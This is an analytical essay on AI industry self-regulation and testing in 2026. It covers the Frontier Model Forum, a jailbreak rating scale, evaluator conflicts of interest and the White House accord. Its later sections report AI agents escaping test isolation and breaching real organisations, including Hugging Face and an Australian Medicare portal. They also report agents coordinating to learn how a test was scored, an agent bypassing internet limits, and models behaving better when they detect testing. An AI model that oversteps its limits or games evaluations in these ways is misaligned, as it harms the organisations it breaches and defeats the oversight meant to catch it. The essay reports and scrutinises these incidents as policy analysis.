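The American AI industry already has a body devoted to the safety of frontier models, the Frontier Model Forum, but it does not test them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. To join, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been widely available for at least a year, so a company a few months behind the leaders can qualify. The Forum still had six members in June 2026. xAI was not one of them, although it had signed a testing agreement with CAISI the month before.

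### The Frontier Model Forum

The member companies fund and run the Frontier Model Forum. Each has a representative on the board, and the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists mostly policy executives, including OpenAI's head of national security policy and Anthropic's head of global affairs. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, less than a third of CAISI's budget.

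The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page lists three tasks: identifying good safety practices, advancing safety research and helping people share information. It does not list testing members' models. The Forum publishes advice that members can ignore, and it describes no power to fine, suspend or expel those that do. Its admission rules could give it some influence, since they require a record of safety work, but they don't cover what happens if a member's record gets worse. Each company therefore still evaluates its own models, using whichever parts of the Forum's advice it likes.

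The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports up to the end of July 2026. The first brief, from 2023, explained what red-teaming is. The 2026 briefs cover newer problems, such as whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, how to secure AI agents, and how to test for dangerous knowledge in languages other than English. A May 2025 brief describes the level of biological ability at which members broadly agree that a model may need closer assessment or stronger safeguards. This agreement among rivals is useful because a company that ignores the level can't claim that nobody had defined one. But each company still decides whether its own model has reached that level.

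The Forum has done more for testing by funding outside groups. Its four founders and several philanthropic donors set up the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One grant helped SecureBio, a nonprofit, build the Virology Capabilities Test. Its 322 questions, many with original photographs and microscope images, check whether a model can help someone work out why a virus experiment went wrong. Developers, regulators and academics can all use the test. Another group has written about 1,000 prompts on dangerous bacteria. In late 2025 it was still withholding them while reviewers considered whether publishing them would be a risk.

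In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to warn each other about flaws in models, threats from people trying to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous new abilities. For example, if a researcher at Microsoft finds a way of phrasing requests that makes several companies' models write attack code, Microsoft can share it with OpenAI and Google through the Forum so they can block it before criminals find it. Sharing is voluntary and, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, limited to members. The Forum's lawyers had to design the arrangement so that competitors could talk without breaking antitrust law.

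Outsiders have little way of judging how well this information-sharing works. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reported that members had shared security flaws, safety methods and collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards). The Forum also planned a trial with companies outside its membership. The update did not give the number of warnings or describe a case in which one had prevented harm. Some secrecy is necessary because a published jailbreak helps attackers, but the channel was never meant to inform the public or regulators about accidents. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats information-sharing and incident reporting as separate tools, and warns that merging them could produce a system too narrow for oversight.

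The Frontier Model Forum's most practical work in 2026 is a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. That June, officials and Anthropic had disagreed about how serious one method of bypassing Claude Fable 5's safeguards was, and they had no common scale to settle the question. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes scoring a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures: how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Together, the scores produce a rating from low to critical.

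The first score matters most, and it depends on what attackers can already do without the jailbreak. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* gives the example of a jailbroken model that floods a website with traffic until it fails. Criminals can already buy that service, so the jailbreak scores zero unless it works better. A score of three means the model hacks about as well as it would with no safeguards. The same jailbreak could score lower in two years, once other tools have caught up. The scale is still a draft, with comments open until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then. The Forum also has to find out whether different people give the same jailbreak similar scores.

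### Bodies meant to secure AI systems

The Forum is one of several groups doing work that the 2024 draft order described as securing systems from foreign adversaries. Another is the Coalition for Secure AI, which Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies launched in July 2024 under OASIS, a technical standards organisation. The coalition writes voluntary guidance for building AI systems securely, and its members include security firms and chip makers as well as model developers.

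Trump's July 2025 action plan called for a new information-sharing centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. It would share threat warnings among companies that run critical infrastructure, as similar centres already do within industries such as banking and electricity. Less than a year later, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, advised a House subcommittee against starting new channels, arguing that building on existing relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch" (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The channels he recommended included CAISI's agreements with developers, the older industry centres and the Forum's own arrangement, so he was partly arguing for his own organisation. Trump had meanwhile ordered the Treasury to set up another channel, a clearinghouse for software flaws.

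Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and on whether information a company volunteers to an agency could later become public. Uncertainty on these points hinders sharing, and only the government can remove it.

Companies working alone have found and fixed security flaws. In August 2025 Google reported that Big Sleep, its AI system for finding such flaws, had found 20 previously unknown ones in widely used open-source software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber go further by giving selected security specialists access to models with advanced hacking abilities, so they can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. Meserole cited both as evidence that the same abilities can help defenders.

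Such schemes leave the developer to decide who counts as trusted. Meserole considered small water, energy and health providers with weak defences and outdated systems the most exposed, but a provider without security staff would struggle to use such a model even if it had access. The schemes also protect other people's software but do little to stop someone stealing the model.

A rival can copy much of a model without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, and the new model gains many of the stronger one's abilities without its safeguards. If the developer then publishes the copy, criminals can use it without anyone monitoring them. Meserole told Congress that efforts to secure American infrastructure would fail unless the government and companies also dealt with distillation. American developers have a commercial reason to agree,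 because distillation helps their competitors, but his point about the missing safeguards holds regardless.

### What became of the 2023 promises

Companies had promised to protect their model weights well before any of these schemes began. In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 of them to sign voluntary commitments, and Apple joined the following year. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks, investing in protecting unreleased weights and labelling AI-generated content.

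*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) divided eight commitments into specific actions and scored each company on whether public documents showed it had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. The six members of the Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, must therefore have averaged a little over 50%. Meta was the only Forum member to score zero. It had been giving away the weights of its main models, so it had less to protect than the others, though the commitment covered its unreleased models.

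The scores measure what companies disclose, so a developer that guards its weights well but doesn't say how would score zero. Companies have good reasons to keep security details from thieves, but they can describe their security in general terms or have an outsider inspect it and report the conclusion. Eleven companies disclosed nothing, so a government relying on their disclosures could not tell whether they had good security or none.

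The Forum members' lead doesn't show that membership improved their behaviour. The Forum admits only companies that build or deploy the largest models and already do safety work, and those companies would probably have scored well without joining. The commitments also suited them better than they suited Adobe, Nvidia and Palantir, which signed much the same promises as OpenAI despite having very different businesses. The researchers recommended tailoring such pledges to particular companies. They also criticised the vague wording, which often made it hard to tell what would count as keeping a promise. Above all, the White House had created no way to monitor the promises or tell the public what companies had done.

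Newer pledges have similar weaknesses. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" with Canada, France and four other countries. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the pledges.

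On 4 December, King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles, named after his Scottish estate, at Buckingham Palace. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended. The principles ask developers and the organisations that use their models to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The words "proportionate" and "foreseeable" would give a future researcher the same trouble in scoring the principles.

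### Who pays the outside evaluators, and who lets them in

Independent evaluators could check such promises, but they depend on the companies that make the promises. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies, estimated that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, published after the White House accord of September 2026, describes how evaluators work with developers.

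METR, one of the best-known organizations that evaluate AI models, does not accept payment from AI companies or their employees. The companies do give it free use of their products, free computing power, and access to models that the public can't use. METR disclosed that this gives it a reason to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also shares a building with some of the companies' staff, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has since adopted a policy on conflicts of interest.

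Financial ties can be indirect. SecureBio evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after receiving a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI had helped finance. The fund had several donors, and an outside institute ran it at first, so OpenAI had no obvious way to punish SecureBio through it. The consultancy Accenture has a more direct conflict, because it promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses and also supplies the evaluators that Anthropic agreed in September to place inside the company. NPR found no mention of the possible conflict in either company's press releases.

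Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will usually have crossed paths during their careers. The same thing happens in nuclear safety, where he had worked. Disclosure is a reasonable way to handle friendships, but it works less well for dependence on access, because a reader who knows that METR needs the companies' goodwill still can't tell whether that softened a particular finding.

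Developers also control how much time evaluators get. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before releasing it, but SecureBio got four. SecureBio had already cut back its planned tests. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. In four days, a team can run a prepared set of questions, but it could hardly recruit beginners and measure how much the model helps them with laboratory work.

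No common rule governs what evaluators may publish. Some put their full reports on their own websites. In other cases the public sees only what the developer includes in its "system card", the document that comes with a new model, which may not explain how the results were reached. Conrad Stosz, who heads governance at the research nonprofit Transluce and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that "transparency is quite poor overall right now". AEF-1 addresses this problem with a list of questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest. The missing day became public only through SecureBio's answers to them.

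The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) also works on standards, but no evaluator can make a developer accept them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, said companies "have all the bargaining power". If an evaluator refuses to complete an evaluation in four days, the developer can find another evaluator or release the model without one. Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluation and specify how thorough it must be.

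Testers would still face some problems if they had more time. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, said it was very hard to know whether test results would hold in other settings. Models increasingly recognise that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Government testers face the same difficulty. Mallen still thought testing had produced strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue goals beyond the task.

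Britain has tried to build a wider profession for checking AI systems, work known there as assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. But independent firms were a relatively small part of the market and faced "numerous barriers". The total includes developers and users that check their own systems, so it doesn't show how many firms could test a frontier model.

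In June 2026 the UK government and BCS, the professional body for computing, started a consortium to address some of the weaknesses in AI assurance. It will define the skills that assurance workers need, write a voluntary code of ethics and list the information they need from the companies they assess, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*. Accountants settled similar questions long ago, but a customer hiring an AI assurance firm in 2026 had no recognised qualification to look for and no guarantee that the developer would answer the firm's questions.

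### A standards authority without the government

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to create a stronger body than the Forum, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or in early 2027, without government oversight.

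The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would also explain how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Those are the gaps the 2025 study and the evaluators identified. It was undecided whether the authority would test models itself. Some people in the working group thought CAISI had too few resources and wanted to add to its tests, but nobody had settled how the authority and CAISI would divide the work.

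Google, OpenAI and Anthropic modelled their planned AI authority on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA can inspect firms, fine them and expel them from the business because federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI authority would at first have neither compulsory membership nor a government supervisor. The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new rules. White House officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) noted that the body's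 enforcement powers were still unknown.

Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though their models might qualify later under a threshold the authority would choose. Three companies would then help decide when their competitors needed testing. Some people in the industry feared that this would raise the cost of entering the market, especially for open-model developers who had no part in writing the standards.

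The government's competition enforcers have similar worries. Dario Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new rules, and warned that the request could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Without some legal protection, though, an agreement among rivals to delay releases until an evaluator has finished testing could be unlawful.

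For scientific advisers, the working group also considered Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. It had not yet approached everyone on its list. Either adviser would bring expertise, but if Barnes were chosen, METR might need certification from a body that its own founder advised. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted the approach, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by setting up another organisation.

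### Expertise, speed and access

Supporters of industry-led evaluation point to the companies' expertise, and the Forum has used some of it well to agree on common terms and a way to compare jailbreaks. But its most useful contribution to testing, the virology test, came from a nonprofit that it helped to fund. That arrangement combined industry funding with outside expertise, and the companies did not have to evaluate themselves.

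Supporters also expect companies to move faster than governments, and individual companies do, as Google's work on software flaws showed. Groups of competitors have been slow. The Forum's members took 20 months to sign an agreement to warn each other about threats, and its draft scale for jailbreaks came more than three years after its founding. CAISI, by contrast, had finished more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

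An industry body could help most by getting evaluators access to models. It could require every member to give a certified evaluator 20 business days with each new model and let the evaluator publish the results. It could also arrange for rival developers to test one another's models before release, as Musk proposed in September. Rivals have the necessary skills and computers, and no commercial reason to be lenient. But they also have a reason to exaggerate problems, and few developers would want to give a competitor an unreleased model.

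No existing body requires anything of this kind, and commercial pressure explains much of the reluctance. Some in the industry had wanted the federal review before release to last only 14 days, so companies would probably resist a private rule of four weeks. A company that accepted it alone would give its rivals a four-week head start. The rule would therefore have to bind all the leading developers, but the planned authority would not include Meta at first.

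A law could bind all frontier developers. On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would require those operating in the country to allow independent evaluation, backed by a new regulator and "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement included no draft legislation, start date or definition of which companies the requirement would cover.

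## The 2026 testing incidents and the White House accord

The Australian government had a recent reason to want independent evaluation. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's AI agents got into a data portal for Medicare, the country's national health insurance system, and the company did not tell the government for 12 weeks. In several other cases that year, models reached real computers outside the tests or training runs that were supposed to contain them. President Trump responded by signing a voluntary accord with executives from six American technology companies on 29 September.

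### Tests that reached real systems

Hacking tests are meant to run on isolated machines, but the isolation can fail if somebody leaves an internet connection open or the model finds a way out. The model may then attack a real organisation while trying to finish its task. Testers often switch off the safeguards, so a model that gets out may be more dangerous than the version customers use.

The best-documented case is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

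OpenAI published that report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, and METR and Redwood Research published their own findings the same day. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored and were less interested in stealing the answers. An agent that understands the scoring could get high marks without the ability the test is meant to measure, so such an incident also casts doubt on the test results.

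METR depends on developers for access, but its findings were unflattering to OpenAI, and readers could compare them with the company's account. Others are still investigating. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, and on the day Trump signed the accord, a California legal nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

Anthropic disclosed its own cases on 30 July. Three of its models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of which ran as early as April, at least three months before the disclosure. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that harmful code from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

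These disclosures matter because, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered never noticed. By the end of September, AI companies and security researchers were investigating thousands of problematic incidents, though many probably harmed nobody.

Models also reached real outside systems by accident in tests that Meta and Google ran with Irregular, an AI security contractor, and in tests that UK AISI ran in July. UK AISI does not sell models, so commercial pressure is a poor explanation for its mistake. Anyone testing a model that is good at finding weak points in networks has to build a test network without any, and government staff can get that wrong too. Having officials run the tests would remove a conflict of interest, but would not by itself make the tests safer.

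### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

OpenAI had asked the agent in the Medicare case to research medical spending, not to pass a hacking test, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public models. It first tried to get unpublished data from a government health statistics agency and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into a Medicare statistics portal and took both public and non-public data.

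OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past test and training runs in a review prompted by the attack on Hugging Face. The company waited until 10 September, then emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for public tip-offs.

The government was slow as well. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public later that month. If companies are required to report such problems, the government will need an office that expects the reports and knows whom to call.

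OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or other personal information, deleted anything or kept its access. The Australian government set up a task force, began reviewing its own computer security and is considering whether the breach broke Australian law.

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. Sam Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had since learned that it was better to warn people early, even with partial information. He said OpenAI would notify anyone affected immediately in future.

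Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written to the agency, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. The disclosure is the best thing to be said for OpenAI's conduct, but it is worrying that the Australian government learned about an intrusion into its own website only because OpenAI looked for it and chose to report it.

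By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for other cases. CAISI's annual budget would cover less than three weeks of that search. Governments would have trouble doing the search themselves, because the developer holds the records and many of these incidents happen long before it gives anyone else the model.

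But OpenAI was still using its own models to search for its own mistakes, and outsiders cannot tell what it has missed. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites, but it was also checking itself.

The Medicare case is a better argument for reporting deadlines than for moving all testing into government. OpenAI found the incident, but nobody could make it report promptly. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. A deadline would have to start when a company first suspects a problem, because otherwise OpenAI could still have spent the same four weeks establishing the facts.

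### Work the companies stopped

Both companies also paused some of their own work. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted external evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

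OpenAI stopped work again in September after an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access on the 20th and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

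A few days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits the company had set for it. Reuters covered the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). EU law requires developers to test such models, but no US federal law does. OpenAI did not need a regulator's approval to release the model, so its decision suggests that it did not treat its safety tests as a formality.

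It is harder to say whether OpenAI would make the same decision again. It shelved the model after two months of bad publicity, with a Senate inquiry under way and a hearing in Sydney a week off. It might have been less cautious under less scrutiny, or if a rival had been about to release something better. OpenAI also decides for itself which test results are bad enough to stop a release and when it is safe to resume, so even people who trust its judgement in September 2026 have no assurance that it will still be sound in 2028.

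### Evaluators inside the companies

In mid-September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly warned about the dangers of AI, and many similar warnings followed on social media. Dario Amodei then published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers should slow down until safeguards could catch up. He proposed three steps: putting outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" but did not promise to admit evaluators to xAI.

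An evaluator who receives a finished model a few days before its release would not have seen OpenAI's agents get into Hugging Face or the Medicare portal, because both incidents happened during the company's internal work. An evaluator working inside the company could ask how staff had isolated a test before it began, read the records afterwards, and notice if nobody had told a victim. This would help only if the company let the evaluator see training runs and publish what they found. The evaluator's employer also matters. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's products.

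Amodei did not think promises would be enough. He said the most effective approach would be to regulate every American frontier developer and require transparency, outside audits and permanent evaluators. Less than three weeks later, he signed an agreement that did not legally require any of these measures.

### The White House accord

Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after meeting technology executives on 29 September. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and develop models, so the accord began without two important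 developers.

The accord is one page long. It describes four layers of checks for companies that train or deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. They should cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and makes sure that staff fix any problems.
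3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

If a model taking a hacking test escaped and reached a hospital's server, the controls should set off an alarm so that staff could stop the test. The internal team would then find out how the model escaped and look for the same fault in other tests. An auditor might later recreate the fault with a harmless target to see whether the alarm went off again. The board committee would read both reports and could ask the chief executive why the escape had happened. But none of the four layers requires the company to tell the hospital, and OpenAI's worst failure in Australia was not giving such notice.

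The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an article by a former government negotiator in Homeland Security News Wire, compares it with the agreements a federal committee makes with companies when foreign investment could threaten national security. Those agreements must be effective, and officials must be able to verify, monitor and enforce them. The accord's signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The negotiator says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a statement. The signatories used the firmer "will" when they promised to meet regularly and establish standards.

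This reading may be slightly too harsh, because the signatories also committed their companies to the framework whether or not it became law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. But the accord has no penalties, and companies do not have to publish their audits.

Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called the accord "deeply unimpressive" because companies can define safety for themselves. Luiza Jarovsky, who writes about AI law, noted that it does not define "alignment" or "robust internal controls", or say how to measure them. A company that reviews test records weekly and one that checks every action its agents take could therefore both claim to comply. The companies' 2023 promises to the Biden White House had the same fault, although the former negotiator thought they were more detailed.

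Other critics objected to the whole approach. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of generative AI, summed up the accord as an agreement not to be regulated. He pointed out that it contains nothing about slowing development, which several of the companies' leaders had supported two weeks earlier. Jeff Ladish, who campaigns for AI safety, wrote, "Self-regulation isn't working."

Zuckerberg described the accord as a first step towards standards for the whole industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance welcomed the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them. The accord's signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time.

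This view has some merit. Competitors who had agreed on little else accepted the same four layers, and Congress could later copy them into a bill. The board committee may also have more effect than its critics expect, because directors who ignored a written warning about an escaped model would find that hard to explain to shareholders or a judge. The first two layers will probably make less difference. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that many developers already have internal safety teams. Most of the accord's value therefore depends on the auditors and directors, and each company chooses its own.

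Crowell & Moring warns that the regular meetings the companies promised may raise antitrust concerns. Competitors who agree on standards can also end up agreeing on how fast to release products, and some plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. The accord does not protect the companies from such claims, so their lawyers may keep the standards vague.

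Meanwhile, other authorities were setting firmer requirements. Some states have passed laws on incident reports and safety audits, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include outside evaluation. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks, which it supervises, until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. This requirement applies to potential victims of the attacks rather than to the companies that built the models.

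### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. The name comes from the term he told federal agencies on the day of the accord to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The group's job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. It also handles the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

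Four officials lead the force:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is in charge.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law.
- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
- Scott Kupor runs the federal government's personnel office.

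Michael and Ferguson are the most interesting choices. Michael led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic and wrote its justification for blacklisting the company, so Anthropic now has to discuss safety with an official who accused it of trying to control military operations. Ferguson had already said he was suspicious of AI companies asking for exemptions from competition law. His agency is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, an official confirmed in Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). He could tell the companies which kinds of cooperation his agency would tolerate, but private plaintiffs could still sue them.

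None of the force's leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which runs the government's main testing centre, or from the Treasury or the civilian cyber agency, which Trump's June order put in charge of parts of the voluntary testing scheme. The force could still consult them, but it was set up to coordinate federal policy and so far has no stated role in testing models.

The force has no stated part in enforcing the accord either, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. Trump said he had formed the group following the accord, but he had been planning an AI task force since September. He gave no timeline in his announcement. Crowell & Moring, citing press reports, says the force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which would make it due around 1 February 2027.

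Clayton has said the group will study existing law and what Congress could do. He told The Wall Street Journal that financial regulators such as the SEC and the Federal Reserve had worked with the industry to develop ways of modelling risk. The comparison is incomplete because those regulators had legal powers over the banks and brokers they worked with, whereas Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. If the group's report recommends a law, Clayton will have to persuade Trump to change his position.

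On 5 November the Justice Department created a separate Super Intelligence Task Force to work with Clayton's group. Its job is to stop foreign governments, international criminals and fraudsters from compromising American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The 2024 draft order would have given similar work, securing systems from foreign adversaries, to industry-led agencies. Trump has instead put prosecutors in charge of it, while companies remain responsible for checking their own models.

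### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when officials from the force met representatives of the six companies. The White House listed SpaceX, instead of xAI, as Musk's company. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to the following:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce a process for the internal controls that should keep models out of systems they are not meant to enter.
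- By 31 January 2027, the companies will have minimum internal standards for those controls. An independent committee of each company's board "will aim" to meet by the same date to review whether the company is complying with the accord.

The companies must also produce plans by the end of December for dealing with cybersecurity and biosecurity risks, according to Faisal (2026), *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Faisal notes that no date is set for completing an audit, and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to cover.

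Companies must hire auditors a month before the deadline for settling the minimum standards, so an auditor who started in early January might have no agreed standards to check the company against. The companies also write those standards, so one could pass its audit against a minimum too low to prevent another Hugging Face attack. Still, these are the first commitments under the accord that a company could visibly miss, because by New Year reporters will be able to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is.

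Faisal, citing Semafor, says the force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum. Using an existing group saves time, but its membership differs from the accord's. In June, Microsoft and Amazon belonged to the forum, but Nvidia and xAI did not. Smaller laboratories were already unhappy that the government was keeping its testing rules private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). They will have little say in standards that pass through a group they are too small to join.

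The meeting also addressed public fears that AI had found a way to break the encryption that protects banking and private messages. Officials and the companies repeated the government's view that the recent discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They had good reason to say little, since publishing the details could help criminals. But people outside the meeting had to take the word of the government and of companies whose discoveries had caused the concern.

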